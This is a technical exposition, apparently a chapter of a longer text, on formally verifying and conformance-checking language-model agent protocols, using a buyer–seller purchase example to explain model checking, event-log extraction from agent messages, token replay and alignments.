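MCMAS also checks formulas in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what a group of agents can bring about no matter what the others do. The formula ⟨⟨Seller⟩⟩F paid means the Seller can force a payment. It is false in any model that lets the Buyer do nothing. The formula ⟨⟨Buyer, Seller⟩⟩F closed is true, because the two can close the conversation if they cooperate.

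### From the protocol to the program

None of these checks shows that b2, the Buyer that accepted without a quote, follows the protocol. Singh and Chopra (2009) define separate correctness properties for protocols, roles and agents, and treat an agent as compliant if it discharges its commitments. Proving compliance in advance requires a model of the agent as well as the protocol. In *Engineering Commitment-Based Multiagent Systems*, Xing and Singh (2003) proved that certain models of agent behaviour always satisfy certain patterns of commitments, so a designer can assemble a system from matching models and patterns.

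Model checking an agent before it runs is rarely possible when the agent comes from another firm, because the vendor may treat its design as a trade secret. Venkatraman and Singh therefore built their model from the messages of an actual run and checked the CTL formulas against that model, so a passing result covers only that run.

If the code is available, a checker can execute it. Agent Java PathFinder, which grew out of work by Bordini, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, runs agent programs whose beliefs are explicit and tries every input the program could receive at each point. It checks properties written as LTL formulas, which can also refer to beliefs. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) used it in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* to check a cruise-control agent with four inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed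 limit, and whether the driver is braking or accelerating. They proved that once the car has believed it safe to accelerate, it will always either come to believe so again or be braking. The proof allowed every combination of inputs, covered 949 states and took almost 19 minutes.

The largest NetBill check covered 460 million states in about the same time. The machines and methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests how much slower it is to execute a program than to step through a model of a protocol.

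### An assumption that a monitor can watch

Ferrando and colleagues reduced the work of model checking by assuming that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never accelerates and brakes at the same time. The same proof then needed 355 states and less than five minutes. But it now depended on drivers behaving as assumed, so they wrote the assumption as a trace expression, which they used first to generate the model checker's inputs and then to monitor the real inputs.

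To test this, they changed the agent so that it no longer overrode the driver. The property was now false for unrestricted inputs but still true under the assumption. In a motorway simulator, the driver could crash the car by accelerating in unsafe conditions, and the monitor logged a broken assumption as soon as the driver accelerated. In a deployed system, such an alarm could trigger a switch to human control or a fail-safe program.

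The same idea would suit a Seller, whose designer might prove that it never ships at the wrong price, assuming that no Buyer accepts without a quote. A monitor would report at 10:04 that b2 had broken this assumption, and from then on the proof would no longer apply to order-2. The 2018 version could not yet express this assumption, because it could restrict which inputs occur together but not their order. *An Unexpected Journey* (Ferrando, 2019) also shows how to check LTL properties on a trace expression itself, so a designer can look for faults in the expression before using it as a monitor.

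### Letting the language model do anything

A tool like Agent Java PathFinder cannot step through a language model. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) checks neural agents directly, including those with feed-forward and recurrent networks. A large language model that samples its output is much harder to check.

One way around the problem is to leave the model's behaviour out of the proof. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) treat the language model as an oracle that may return any action from a fixed list, and prove that the software around it never lets a forbidden effect through. The proof is deductive, so a program called Dafny checks a chain of logical steps instead of visiting states one by one. For the Buyer, the list would contain request, accept, reject and payment, and the software would refuse an accept sent before a quote. Like the proof for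 Kiko's adapters, this one holds whichever action the model returns.

This proves only what the surrounding software enforces. Moon and Varshney assume that every outside effect passes through that software, so the proof would not cover a Buyer that could also send e-mail. It also doesn't cover whether messages are truthful. And because the oracle may keep choosing actions that the software refuses, no proof of this kind can show that the Buyer will ever pay.

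Dantas and colleagues describe two related systems. AgentVerify treats the language model as an oracle inside a finite-state machine and checks temporal rules about memory, tool calls and human approval. AgentProof extracts the workflow graph from agents built with four common frameworks, and checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy on human approval. These faults lie in the connections between steps, so they are worth fixing whichever model the agent uses. But AgentProof needs the complete graph before the run, and most deployed agents plan as they go.

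Another option is to check the agent's plan. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to translate a written plan into a Kripke structure and the expected behaviour into LTL. A Kripke structure is a graph whose states are labelled with what is true in them. A model checker then checked the plan against the expected behaviour. On a simplified set of planning problems, GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 96.3%, a measure that accounts for both missed faults and false alarms. Dantas and colleagues point out that nobody verified whether the generated structures meant the same as the plans. Even a correct result applies only to the plan, which the agent may not follow.

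### Following the most likely words

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, include the model's probabilities in the check. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Their tool, LLMCHECKER, builds a tree from these probabilities:

1. It gives the model a starting text and reads off the probabilities of the next token.
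2. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, or until it has k of them.
3. It makes each of these tokens a new state, and sends the remaining probability to a terminal state that stands for everything it left out.
4. It repeats this from each new state until the text has grown by L tokens.

The result is a Markov chain, a graph with a probability on each arrow. The model checker Storm then evaluates properties written in PCTL, a version of CTL with probabilities. One such property is the probability of reaching a text that contains more male than female terms.

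One test started from the text "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and L = 5. For Mistral-7B, the checker found a 3.65% probability of male-leaning text and a 0.30% probability of female-leaning text. The chain for the male-leaning property had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. In a copyright test with α = 0.9 and k = 5, the probability that five new tokens would closely match the opening of *Lolita* was 33% for Gemma-7B and 6% for Gemma-2B. Those chains had about 1,800 states.

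These figures are exact for the tree but are only minimums for the model. With α = 0.8, the checker may drop a fifth of the probability at every token, so after five tokens it may have followed as little as 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, of the total. It may follow even less if the limit k stops the selection first. The 3.65% could therefore be far too low. In a test of readability with α = 0.6 and ten tokens, the guaranteed share falls to 0.6%. A direct comparison over two tokens showed a smaller loss, with Gemma-2B's probability of male-leaning text dropping from 0.5% with k = 32,000 to 0.4% with k = 9.

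A minimum probability of violation can show that an agent may break a rule, but not that violations are rare. This problem gets worse as conversations get longer. If a purchase conversation takes 300 tokens, a tree that keeps 99% of the probability at every token may still cover only 5% of the total probability.

Branching on whole messages would make the tree much smaller. After a quote, the Buyer can accept, reject or send something illegal, which gives three branches instead of thousands. The model then needs a probability for each message. *AgentGuard* (2025) learns a model of this sort from the agent's observed behaviour.

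### What several agents cost

Dantas and colleagues examine how verification gets harder as the number of agents grows. The time to check a CTL property of one agent is polynomial in the size of the model, but checking several agents running together is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate descriptions. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case, which is consistent with the billion states of ten purchases.

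Questions about strategy can be harder still. Checking an ATL formula takes polynomial time in the size of the joint model if every agent sees the whole state. If agents see only part of it and remember everything they have seen, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every case. Dantas and colleagues regard these conditions as realistic because language-model agents don't see each other's reasoning. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since an agent with a limited context and no other storage cannot remember everything. Most protocol rules also don't need ATL, because they concern only the order of messages, as in "no accept without a quote". ATL is needed for claims about strategy, such as "the Seller can force a payment".

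According to the survey, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, far fewer than the theory might suggest. The survey's two multi-agent studies, AgentVerify and a checker for assigning tasks to robots, both model the whole system as a single automaton rather than as separate agents running at the same time. One purchase has at most five messages and fits easily within this limit, but ten Buyers competing for the Seller's last item could exchange up to 50.

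## Turning agents' messages into an event log

Checking running agents requires a record of the messages they sent, whereas model checking requires only a model. Agents rarely keep that record as a table of cases and activities. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes raw agent logs as flat text without a standard structure. The log of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Someone has to convert this text into an event log, and a mistake in the conversion can make it look as if an agent broke a protocol that it followed.

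### Six messages from two purchases

Suppose the Buyer agent b1 needs both paper and toner, and asks the Seller agent s1 about them at almost the same time.

| Message | Time | From | To | Text | Reply to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 9:00 | b1 | s1 | What would a box of paper cost? | |
| m2 | 9:01 | b1 | s1 | I also need a toner cartridge. How much? | |
| m3 | 9:02 | s1 | b1 | The paper is 20 euros. | m1 |
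| m4 | 9:03 | b1 | s1 | That works for me. | m3 |
| m5 | 9:04 | s1 | b1 | 60 euros for the toner. | m2 |
| m6 | 9:05 | b1 | s1 | Too expensive, I'll do without. | m5 |

The conversion takes five steps:

1. **Choose the events.** Keep the messages between the agents and leave out their reasoning, searches and calls to the language model. For a protocol written in BSPL, keep each receipt as well as each sending. If an agent acts through a tool, the tool call is the event. When b1 calls a payment tool, that call is the payment, while the sentence "I've just paid" is only a claim.
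2. **Record the details.** Each event needs a sender, a receiver, the sender's role, the content and the cause, which is the earlier message it answers. The role has to go in separately because one agent can play several.
3. **Assign each event to a conversation.**
4. **Put the events of each conversation in order.**
5. **Name the activity.** The name must be one that the protocol uses, such as "quote".

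This is the result:

| Case | Message | From → to | Sender's role | Activity | Content | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| order-3 | m1 | b1 → s1 | Buyer | request | paper | |
| order-3 | m3 | s1 → b1 | Seller | quote | 20 euros | m1 |
| order-3 | m4 | b1 → s1 | Buyer | accept | | m3 |
| order-4 | m2 | b1 → s1 | Buyer | request | toner | |
| order-4 | m5 | s1 → b1 | Seller | quote | 60 euros | m2 |
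| order-4 | m6 | b1 → s1 | Buyer | reject | | m5 |

Order-4 is complete and conforms to the protocol. Order-3 has broken no rule so far, but the goods and the payment are still due.

### Which messages belong together

Each case should be one run of the protocol, which here is a single purchase. Raw data often suggests a different grouping, such as all messages between two agents. If the converter groups everything between b1 and s1 into one case, the trace mixes two runs: request, request, quote, accept, quote, reject. The Petri net for the purchase protocol does not allow the second request, although neither agent did anything wrong.

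Another common choice of case is one run of one agent. *COMPASS* (Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth) uses it for an agent that answers questions from a database, with the agent's actions, thoughts and observations as events. Running 69 questions ten times each gave 690 cases. In the log, the agent went straight from a search to a database query more often in runs it rated as failures (14%) than in runs it rated as successes (9%). This choice suits an agent that works alone on one question per run. But b1's run covers two purchases, and the messages b1 sent are request, request, accept, reject, with no quote.

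The safest way to group messages is by a conversation identifier, such as an order number that the Buyer's software creates with the request and both sides copy into every later message. Ordinary software should do the copying, because a language model may copy the wrong number. Some identifiers can be too broad to separate conversations. In A2A, a context identifier can cover several related tasks, so both of b1's purchases might share one.

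Reply links are the next best evidence. The text of m4 doesn't mention a product, but m4 is a reply to m3, which is a reply to m1, so it belongs to the paper order. FIPA's message format already had fields for both a conversation identifier and a reply link.

Without either, the converter has to guess. If it puts unclear messages in the most recently opened conversation, m4 goes to the toner order, whose trace becomes request, accept, quote, reject. The checker then wrongly reports that b1 accepted without a quote, which b2 actually did in order-2.

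Letting the converter assign a message to any conversation where the protocol allows it would remove the false alarm, but it would also hide real violations. For example, if b1 had accepted the toner before receiving its price, the converter would assign the accept to the paper conversation, and the violation would go undetected.

### When one event belongs to two orders

Suppose b1 had accepted both quotes and settled them with a single payment of 80 euros. A conventional event log assigns each event to only one case. Copying the payment into both traces preserves the message sequence, but the log shows payments totalling 160 euros. A rule that the payment must match the quote also fails in both orders, because neither quote was for 80 euros. Merging the orders into one case again produces the trace with two requests in a row.

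An object-centric event log removes this limit because each event can refer to any number of objects. Each object has a type, such as order, parcel or agent. The payment is then one event that refers to order-3, order-4, b1 and s1. A program can still extract one trace per order to check the sequence of messages. To check the price, it finds the orders that the payment refers to, adds up their quotes and compares the sum with 80. The designer still has to decide whether the protocol allows joint payments.

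The same format helps when more agents take part. If s1 asks a warehouse agent to ship the paper, the shipment belongs to both the purchase and the conversation between s1 and the warehouse agent. Dorsch and colleagues plan to use object-centric methods to extend their work to multi-agent systems.

### Why clocks can mislead

Each machine stamps events with its own clock. If s1's clock is two minutes fast, the quote s1 sent at 9:02 is stamped 9:04, while b1's accept is stamped 9:03. Sorting by time gives request, accept, quote, and the checker again reports a violation that never happened.

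In 1978 Leslie Lamport showed how to order events without relying on clocks. One event comes causally before another if the same agent did the first and then the second, if the first sends a message that the second receives, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Regardless of the clock times, the quote comes before the accept because b1 received the quote before it accepted.

To record this order, every agent keeps a counter, adds one to it for each event, and attaches the new value to each message it sends. When a message arrives with a higher value than the agent's counter, the agent raises its counter to that value, then adds one. In the example, b1 sends its two requests at 1 and 2. The Seller receives them at 2 and 3 and sends the quote for the paper at 4. The Buyer receives the quote at 5 and accepts at 6, so the accept has a higher number than the quote even if s1's clock is wrong.

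A lower number alone doesn't prove that one event could have influenced another. To determine this, each agent can keep a vector clock, which has a separate counter for every agent. For instance, if the goods and the payment were each sent before the other arrived, the vector clocks show that neither could have influenced the other.

Timestamps can lead to a wrong verdict even when the clocks are perfect. Suppose the protocol said that the Seller must not ship until the payment has arrived. The Buyer pays at 9:07, s1 ships at 9:08, and the payment reaches s1 at 9:09. A checker that compares sending times passes the conversation because the payment was sent first, although s1 shipped before receiving it. Causal order reveals the violation, because no chain of messages leads from the payment to the shipment.

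Agents have to record receipts and counters while they run, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. If reply links are all the log has, they determine only part of the order, and the checker should treat the rest as unknown.

### What agent tracing records

Tracing software already records what many language-model agents do, and developers use it mainly to find errors, delays and costs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for these records. The basic unit is the span, which describes one operation, with a start time, an end time and usually a link to the parent operation that triggered it.

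In OpenTelemetry, a "trace" is a tree of linked spans, which may not match a case. For example, Anthropic's add-ins for Excel, Word and other office programs export a separate tree for every user turn. If a purchase took several turns, a converter that treated each tree as a case could put a quote and its accept in different cases.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to the operations and fields of language-model agents. They cover only part of what a protocol check needs:

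| Needed for the check | What tracing offers | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | Agent name and identifier, link to the parent operation | The application may not supply the names |
| Role | No field for Buyer or Seller | "User" in the chat history is a different kind of role |
| Case | Conversation identifier | Required only when available |
| Content | Chat history and the model's replies | Off by default |
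| Order | Start and end times | Each machine uses its own clock |
| Cause | Link to the parent operation | Breaks unless both systems pass it on |
| Activity | Operation, such as "chat" or "execute_tool" | A quote and an accept can both be "chat" |

The lack of message content in traces is the most serious problem for checking free-text messages. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) gives good reasons for leaving it out: prompts contain personal data and can exceed the size limits of the systems that store traces. A firm that wants to check a protocol could avoid storing whole conversations by recording only the message type, order number and price.

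Switching content on can cause a different problem, duplicate events. The input field holds the chat history that the model received, so m1 can reappear in every later call. If the converter turns each copy into an event, the log will show b1 repeating its request. The converter has to use message identifiers to keep each message only once.

Sampling can cause similar problems. Tracing systems may keep only some traces to save space, and Holloran explains that the decision can depend on fields set when a span begins. If the system keeps the accept but drops the quote, the log shows a false violation. To avoid this, the system should keep or drop whole conversations. If events are missing anyway, a checker may still be able to infer what must have happened in the gap.

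The conventions are also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran found everything in that repository still marked "Development", so field names may change. Anyone who builds a converter should note which version of the conventions each log follows.

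Adoption began before there was a stable version. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its developer platform in October as a public beta. OpenAI lets organisations download an agent session's traces in OpenTelemetry's format if they have enabled the export.

The same information can still appear under different names. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* lists seven field names for a user's identity alone. Drupal, a web publishing system, had a similar problem with conversations. According to Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, every program that showed which calls belonged together had to decode undocumented tags and rebuild the grouping itself. When the developers added a new tag, no existing program read it. The proposed fix is to use the standard conversation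 identifier.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* lets application developers add that identifier themselves. The component that adds it handles every message, so it could also add the protocol role, message type, reply link and counter. Tracing doesn't expose a model's private reasoning, as Wang notes, but that reasoning isn't needed to check rules about messages.

### Deciding what a sentence means

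The activity names in the log above are obvious to a person who has read the messages, but a program has only the text, and the same text can have different meanings. "That works for me" accepts a price when it follows a quote, but agrees to a date when it follows "We could deliver on Tuesday". Each such message must be labeled as "accept" or not before the purchase protocol can be checked.

The labeller needs to see the message being answered. It also needs a "none of these" label for replies such as "That works for me if you can do 18 euros", a counter-offer that is neither an accept nor a reject. But the labeller should not see which messages the protocol allows next, because it might then choose a permitted label and hide a violation.

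The most reliable solution is structured output, where the agent must pick a message type from a fixed list when it sends a message and can add free text. The Seller's software then acts on the same label that the checker later reads. The type and the text may still disagree, as when an agent picks "accept" and writes "if you can do 18 euros". The protocol should therefore make the type binding, and a separate check can look for contradictions. Structured output also requires the other firm's agent to use the same list.

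When the messages are free text, the simplest labeller is a set of written rules, such as "if the reply to a quote contains 'works for me', label it accept". Rules take little compute, they produce the same label every time, and anyone can see why a message got its label. They fail on wording that their author didn't expect. The rule above would label a counter-offer containing "works for me" as an accept, and it would miss an acceptance worded "Go ahead".

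A trained classifier or a language model handles varied wording better and can use the context, but it is harder to predict. A language model may label the same sentence differently on another run or after an update. The designer should have people label a random sample of messages and compare their labels with the automatic ones, separately for each activity. A labeller that is right 98% of the time may still miss half of the rejects if rejects are rare.

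Structured output seems clearly best for messages between firms, with a language model as the fallback for agents that don't support it. Rules are still useful for extracting order numbers and prices.

### Evidence from hospital letters

Some of the best evidence on extracting event logs from free text comes from records written by people. *LLM-Orchestrated Conformance Checking in Stroke Care Without Computer-Interpretable Guidelines* (Leonardi, Montani and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn 463 discharge letters from an Italian hospital into the same number of patient traces, with an average of 47 activities each.

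The model had to take activity names from a reference list that matched each standard name with its variants. The same model had compiled the list from the letters, and doctors had checked it. If an activity was not on the list, the model could create a new name in the same style.

Doctors compared a random 20% of the traces, about 93, with the original letters. They checked the activity names, their order and any available times, and judged every trace correct and usable. The share of faulty traces is therefore probably below about 3% (at 95% confidence).

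The study does not report accuracy for single events, however. Those 93 traces contained about 4,400 activities, so at least one was very likely wrong or missing. The doctors may have overlooked small errors or judged them unimportant. They also reviewed finished traces instead of labelling the letters independently, which makes omissions harder to notice.

The study then checked the traces against 50 rules from a stroke guideline and found more than 86% conformance. The paper describes this figure once as a share of traces and once as a result for the rules, so it is unclear how many patients it covers. Extraction problems can also affect verdicts in the published code. One rule requires doctors to remove a clot within six hours of stroke onset. If a trace contains no onset event, the program uses the time of the first event instead. A patient who reached the hospital four hours after onset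 and had the procedure five hours later could then pass, although nine hours had gone by.

The result is encouraging for agent logs, especially since newer models are stronger, but the accuracy may not carry over. A doctor writes a discharge letter as a summary for other readers, whereas a message such as "That works for me" makes sense only as part of an exchange.

### Keeping more than one label

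The longer a conversation is, the more likely it is to contain a wrong label. If each label has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, there is a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>) that at least one of the five labels in a completed purchase is wrong. For an average stroke trace, which has 47 activities, the chance would be 61%.

A wrong label can create a false violation or hide a real one. If only 1% of purchases actually break the protocol, most reported violations could be labelling errors. An estimated violation rate can be corrected for these errors, but the correction doesn't identify the mislabelled conversations. Errors may also cluster. If the labeller always misreads a phrase that agent b1 often uses, fewer conversations contain an error than if errors were independent, but b1 appears to break the protocol every time it uses that phrase.

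One option is to keep every plausible label for a message. In *Mining Uncertain Event Data in Process Mining* (2019), Pegoraro and van der Aalst let an event have several possible activities, with or without probabilities. Choosing one activity for each event gives a possible trace. They then compute the smallest and largest deviations from the protocol among these possible traces.

Suppose order-3 ends with goods and payment, and the labeller gives m4 a 90% chance of being an accept and a 10% chance of being an acknowledgement. If m4 is an accept, the trace conforms; otherwise, the Seller shipped without an accept. The conversation therefore has a 90% chance of conforming, and its deviation ranges from zero to a missing accept. If m1 also had only an 80% chance of being a request, and the two labels were independent, the chance of conforming would fall to 72%.

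Each message with two possible labels doubles the number of possible traces, so five such messages give 32 traces and twenty give more than a million. Pegoraro and van der Aalst represent all the traces in one Petri net instead of listing them.

*Conformance Checking over Stochastically Known Logs* (Bogdanov, Cohen and Gal, 2022) uses the probabilities in the comparison itself. Its method searches for the pairing of the uncertain trace with a run of the model that has the lowest total penalty, and the penalty for matching an event depends on how probable its label is. Matching m4 with "accept" adds a small penalty if that label has a probability of 90% and a large one if it has 1%. If the search ignored probabilities, almost any conversation could pass the check through an unlikely label that happened to fit.

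Both methods depend on calibrated probabilities, meaning that about nine in ten of the messages a labeller calls "90% accept" should be accepts. Language models don't always meet that standard, but the designer can test this on the same hand-labelled sample. After that, a person needs to read only the conversations whose verdict depends on a doubtful label. For order-3, that means reading m3 and m4.

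## Replaying the log on a process model

The Petri net for the purchase protocol rejects order-2 at its second event, because b2 accepted without a quote. The rejection doesn't show how far the trace departs from the protocol or whether the later events were in order. Token replay forces the whole trace through the net and counts the errors. Alignment finds the complete run of the net closest to the trace.

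### Counting tokens

In *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, Rozinat and van der Aalst describe a replay that continues after an error. The program puts one token in the start place and fires the transition for each event in turn. If a transition needs a token that isn't there, the program creates one and counts it as missing. At the end it removes one token from the end place and counts any others still in the net as remaining. It also counts every token the net produces or consumes.

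For order-2, whose trace is request, accept, goods, payment, the running totals are:

| Step | Produced | Consumed | Missing | Tokens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a token in start | 1 | 0 | 0 | start |
| request | 2 | 1 | 0 | p1 |
| accept | 4 | 2 | 1 | p1, p3, p4 |
| goods | 5 | 3 | 1 | p1, p4, p5 |
| payment | 6 | 4 | 1 | p1, p5, p6 |
| Silent closing step | 7 | 6 | 1 | p1, end |
| Remove the token from end | 7 | 7 | 1 | p1 |

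One token was missing, in p2, and one remains, in p1. With m for missing, r for remaining, c for consumed and p for produced tokens, the formula is:

fitness = ½ (1 − m/c) + ½ (1 − r/p)

For order-2 this gives ½ (1 − 1/7) + ½ (1 − 1/7) = 6/7, or about 0.86. For a whole log, the program adds up each count over all cases before applying the formula. The places also help locate the error. The missing token in p2 shows that the accept came too soon, and the token left in p1 shows that the quote was still due.

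However, the created tokens can hide later errors. Suppose a trace is request, accept, quote, reject, goods, payment, so that the Buyer both accepts and rejects. The program creates a token for the accept. The token still in p1 then lets the quote fire, which supplies a token for the reject. Replay reports only one missing token, although the net never allows both an accept and a reject. Van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen (2012) explain in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* that replay typically overestimates fitness because surplus tokens flood the net in this way.

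### Finding the closest run

An alignment pairs the trace with a complete run of the net, step by step. The best one for order-2 is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | request | – | accept | goods | payment | – |
| Net | request | quote | accept | goods | payment | silent step |

When both rows show the same activity, the step is a synchronous move and has a cost of 0. A step only in the net is a model move, which means the log lacks an event the protocol requires. A step only in the trace is a log move, an event the protocol doesn't allow at that point. Log moves and model moves each have a cost of 1 by default, but silent steps have a cost of 0 because they never produce an event. Only the inserted quote adds to the cost here, so the total is 1.

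To turn the cost into a fitness value, the program divides it by the cost of the worst case, in which nothing matches:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost of all log events + cost of the cheapest complete run)

In the worst case for order-2, the program skips all four events and inserts the shortest run of the net (request, quote, reject), for a total of 7 skips and insertions. The fitness is 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, the same as for replay.

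The two measures agree here, but not in general:

| Trace | Replay fitness | Alignment cost | Alignment fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| request, accept, goods, payment | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 |
| accept, goods, payment | 0.83 | 2 | 0.67 |
| request, quote, accept, payment | 0.73 | 1 | 0.86 |

The second trace lacks both the request and the quote, but replay creates only one token, in p2. Rozinat and van der Aalst acknowledge that their measure penalises a series of missing events no more than one missing event. The third trace lacks only the goods, but this leaves two tokens behind and keeps the closing step from firing, so replay counts three errors.

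Alignments don't depend on tokens and work with any model that defines complete runs, as *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains. A designer who wrote the purchase protocol as a trace expression could therefore use them too.

Both methods assume that the case is finished. An ordinary alignment of order-3 has a cost of 2 because the order still lacks the goods and the payment, although nobody has broken a rule. A prefix alignment compares the trace with only the beginning of a run, so its cost for order-3 is zero.

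### How the search works

Finding the best alignment is a shortest-path problem. Each node in the graph combines a position in the trace with a marking of the net. Order-2 has five positions, counting the one before the first event, and the net has eight markings, so there are at most 40 nodes. The usual search algorithm, A*, extends the path with the lowest sum of the distance so far and an estimate of the distance remaining. The estimate must never be too high, or A* may miss the best alignment. For example, if the rest of a trace contains two payments and the net can fire payment only once, at least one more log move is needed, so the estimate can safely include it.

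In order-2, the request matches with no penalty. The net can't match the accept, so the program has to skip the accept in the trace or fire the quote in the net, and either adds a penalty of 1. If it fires the quote, all the remaining events match. Every other path has a penalty of at least 1, so the search can stop.

Concurrency makes alignments slow to compute. If a Seller had to complete ten tasks in any order after an accept, that part of the protocol alone would have 1,024 markings, because each task could be done or not done. Every further task doubles the number. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026) prove in *Computational Complexity of Alignments* that even for workflow nets that never hold two tokens in one place and can always finish properly, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like model checking several agents together.

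Checking a log against a simpler model is easier. In nets where every transition has one input and one output place, it takes polynomial time if the number of tokens is fixed. If the number of tokens can grow with the problem, the problem is NP-complete, which still means exponential time for every known algorithm. Process trees, which nest sequences, choices, loops and parallel branches, are also NP-complete in general, but polynomial if each activity name occurs only once. The purchase protocol meets that condition, but a protocol that used "confirm" for two different steps would not. Distinct names therefore make the log easier to check as well as to read.

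The program aligns each case separately, so ten independent purchases need ten small searches instead of one search through a billion joint states. The number of joint states becomes large again when many agents work in parallel on one case, and splitting the check by agent can then help.

### What the costs change

Suppose the protocol also required a safety check after the accept and a thank-you message at the end. With the default costs, a trace missing only the safety check has the same fitness as one missing only the thank-you message, 1 − 1/9 = 0.89. Van der Aalst and colleagues therefore allow different costs, so that skipping a payment, for example, may cost much more than skipping a minor check. They also allow partial matches, so that replacing one kind of inspection with a similar one costs 0.8 instead of 2.

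If skipping the safety check costs 3, the fitness of that trace falls to 0.67. But a very high cost can change the diagnosis. If skipping the check costs 10, the lowest-cost alignment no longer inserts it. Instead, it pairs the trace with the run "request, quote, reject", inserting the reject and treating the accept, the goods, the payment and the thank-you message as four extra events, for a total cost of 5. The output would then show a missing reject instead of a missing safety check, as if the Buyer should have rejected the offer.

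It is safer to find the alignment with equal costs and then weight the deviations by severity. Some rules may be too important to summarize in a score. For a mandatory safety check, the useful result is a list of the cases that skipped it.

### When a high score means little

Fitness can be high even when agents often break an important rule. Rozinat and van der Aalst illustrate their measure with an invented log of 1,459 insurance claims, of which 252 are high-value claims that require an expert's opinion. In 51 of these 252, or one in five, nobody consulted an expert. The log's fitness is still 0.995, because most claims don't need an expert and even the faulty cases follow the model in most other steps.

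A vague model can also get a high score. Suppose a net allows all six purchase activities to occur in any order and any number of times. Every trace of those activities fits it, including order-2, so its fitness is always 1. Researchers call this a flower model, after the shape of the diagram.

Precision measures this fault by comparing what the model allowed with what the log shows. Van der Aalst and colleagues first replace each trace with its closest run, so that every event fits. For each event e, they then count the activities that the model allowed at that point, en<sub>M</sub>(e), and the activities that the log shows after the same earlier events, en<sub>L</sub>(e). Precision is the average ratio over all events in the log:

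precision = (1/|E|) × Σ |en<sub>L</sub>(e)| / |en<sub>M</sub>(e)|

For order-1 and order-2, the replaced log has ten events, since order-2 gains a quote:

| Next event | Events | Seen in the log | Allowed by the net | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| request | 2 | request | request | 1 |
| quote | 2 | quote | quote | 1 |
| accept | 2 | accept | accept, reject | ½ |
| First of goods and payment | 2 | goods, payment | goods, payment | 1 |
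| Second of goods and payment | 2 | the one still due | the one still due | 1 |

The sum is 9, so the purchase net has a precision of 0.9 on these two orders, with a fitness of 0.93. The nine original events fit the flower model without changes, so its fitness is 1, but it always allows all six activities, so its precision is about 0.2.

The purchase net loses precision only because neither Buyer rejected an offer. One more case with a reject would raise precision to 1, although the protocol would be no better. Low precision is therefore a reason to check whether the protocol is too loose or the log lacks some legitimate behaviour, but it is not evidence against the agents.

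### Early tests on interacting services

*Conformance Checking of Service Behavior* (van der Aalst, Dumas and colleagues, 2008) reports the closest early use of these methods on interacting software. It tests a supplier service that receives orders, answers them and allows the customer to change an order once. The paper describes the service's expected behaviour in BPEL, a standard language for describing how web services exchange messages. This abstract description covers only the messages, not the supplier's internal work.

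One program translated the description into a Petri net with 96 places and 84 transitions, and another reduced the net to 27 of each. The researchers ran a supplier and a customer on two separate servers. The servers could not log every message, so the researchers intercepted the network traffic. They grouped the messages into cases by following each message's reference to an earlier one, and altered some to create deviations.

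Token replay then compared 13 short exchanges with the net. All five desirable ones had a fitness of 1.0. The eight undesirable ones scored as follows:

| Undesirable exchange | Fitness |
|---|---|
| The supplier never answers an order | 0.625 |
| The supplier never answers a change request | 0.749 |
| The supplier answers an order that nobody placed | 0.905 |
| The supplier answers the original order again after a change request | 1.0 |
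| The customer requests a change before the first answer | 0.759 |
| The customer requests a change without an order | 0.0 |
| The customer requests a second change after the first one was answered | 0.914 |
| The customer sends two change requests in a row | 0.971 |

Replay detected seven of the eight undesirable exchanges. The eighth had a fitness of 1.0 because the protocol description was faulty and allowed a late answer that its designers had meant to forbid. A forerunner of the precision measure also pointed to this fault from the five desirable exchanges alone, because the net allowed a step that never occurred in them.

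The scores are a poor guide to how serious a deviation is. An answer to an order that nobody placed scored much higher than an order without an answer, even though the unanswered order might just be unfinished. The study shows that the whole process, from intercepting messages to diagnosis, can work between separate programs. But the researchers built both programs and chose the deviations, so the results don't show how well the method would work on real traffic.

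### A monitor for railway software

A more recent study by Vitale, Flammini and colleagues (2026), *Architecting software monitors for control-flow anomaly detection through large language models*, combines alignments with a language model. They studied a Python prototype of the procedure by which a European train gets permission to start a journey. They gave the language model the code and a process model of the procedure, and it inserted the statements that write activity names to the log. The language model was not the agent under observation.

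Four older language models each did this five times, and the researchers ran 50 tests on every version. The tests represented normal behaviour, so low fitness mostly reflected poor logging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average fitness of 86.6%, and covered 82.8% of the expected control flow. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a fitness of only 43.8%.

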